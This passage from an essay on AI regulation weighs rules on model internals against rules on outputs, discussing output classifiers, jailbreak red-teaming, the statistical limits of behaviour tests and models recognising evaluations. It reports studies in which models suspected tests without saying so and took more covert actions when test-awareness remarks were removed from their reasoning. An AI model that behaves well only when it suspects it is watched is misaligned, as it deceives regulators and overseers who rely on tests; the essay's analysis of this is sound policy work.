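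There is some evidence on the other side. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in audits with several turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But these failures all had public benchmarks, and the agents would have much less to work with for a legal category that has no agreed test cases.

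Teaching a model the reasons for a rule also requires those reasons to be consistent. Anthropic researchers tested models from four developers with more than 300,000 queries in which values conflict, and found thousands of cases where the developers' written rules contradicted themselves or were open to interpretation. A model can't learn from training which of two conflicting purposes a court will prefer. Even if the training works, the model may apply the rule through many separate dispositions, leaving an inspector no representation to examine.

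### Writing the rule about outputs and outcomes

Lawmakers can avoid the problem of matching a model's internals by regulating what a system does. The EU's ban on nudification systems already works roughly this way, since a company can comply without finding a feature for nudity. The case for this kind of rule runs as follows:

1. The harm usually comes from an output and its use, such as a published picture or a payment to a swindler.
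2. Some of the facts that make the output unlawful, including consent, reliance and loss, lie outside the model.
3. A company can connect software and human reviewers outside the model to records of these facts, and a court can examine what happened afterwards.
4. A duty about outputs therefore fits the legal category better than a duty to remove a feature, and it stays the same when the company changes its model.

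Classifiers that check prompts and answers are the main tool for meeting such a duty. Experts attacked an early version of Anthropic's system for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. Newer versions rarely block harmless requests. A company can also update a separate classifier after a court ruling without retraining the main model.

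But a classifier also has to learn the category, and it can make the same mistakes as an internal feature. For example, the filters that rated a medical photograph as sexually explicit were separate from any image generator. Human reviewers can consider context and ask for a consent form, but they can't read a billion conversations, so a classifier usually decides which cases they see.

The main objection to output rules is that behaviour tests can't cover every case. If 3,000 independent tests produce no forbidden output, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day would have about 1,000 failures daily. This calculation holds only if the tests resemble real use. Kutasov and colleagues say that a score of 0% on their tests doesn't rule out harmful actions in situations they didn't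 test.

Models can also recognise tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their method to 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6. In ten of them, more than 5% of the transcripts contained signs that the model suspected a test, and in seven of those ten the model never put this suspicion into words. Such suspicion can change behaviour. The Decoder describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models took more covert actions when researchers removed remarks about being tested from the models' written reasoning, and fewer when researchers added such remarks. Good behaviour in tests may therefore show a regulator only how the model acts when it suspects a test.

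Lindsey expects outputs and written reasoning to become less informative, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. This is a reason to look inside a model even when a rule concerns only outputs. The inspector would use internal evidence to judge whether the tests were realistic, without needing a feature that matches the legal category. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to look more like ordinary requests, signs that the model suspected it was being tested tended to become rarer. But their measure can only compare one set of tests with another, and it missed some suspicions that the model openly stated.
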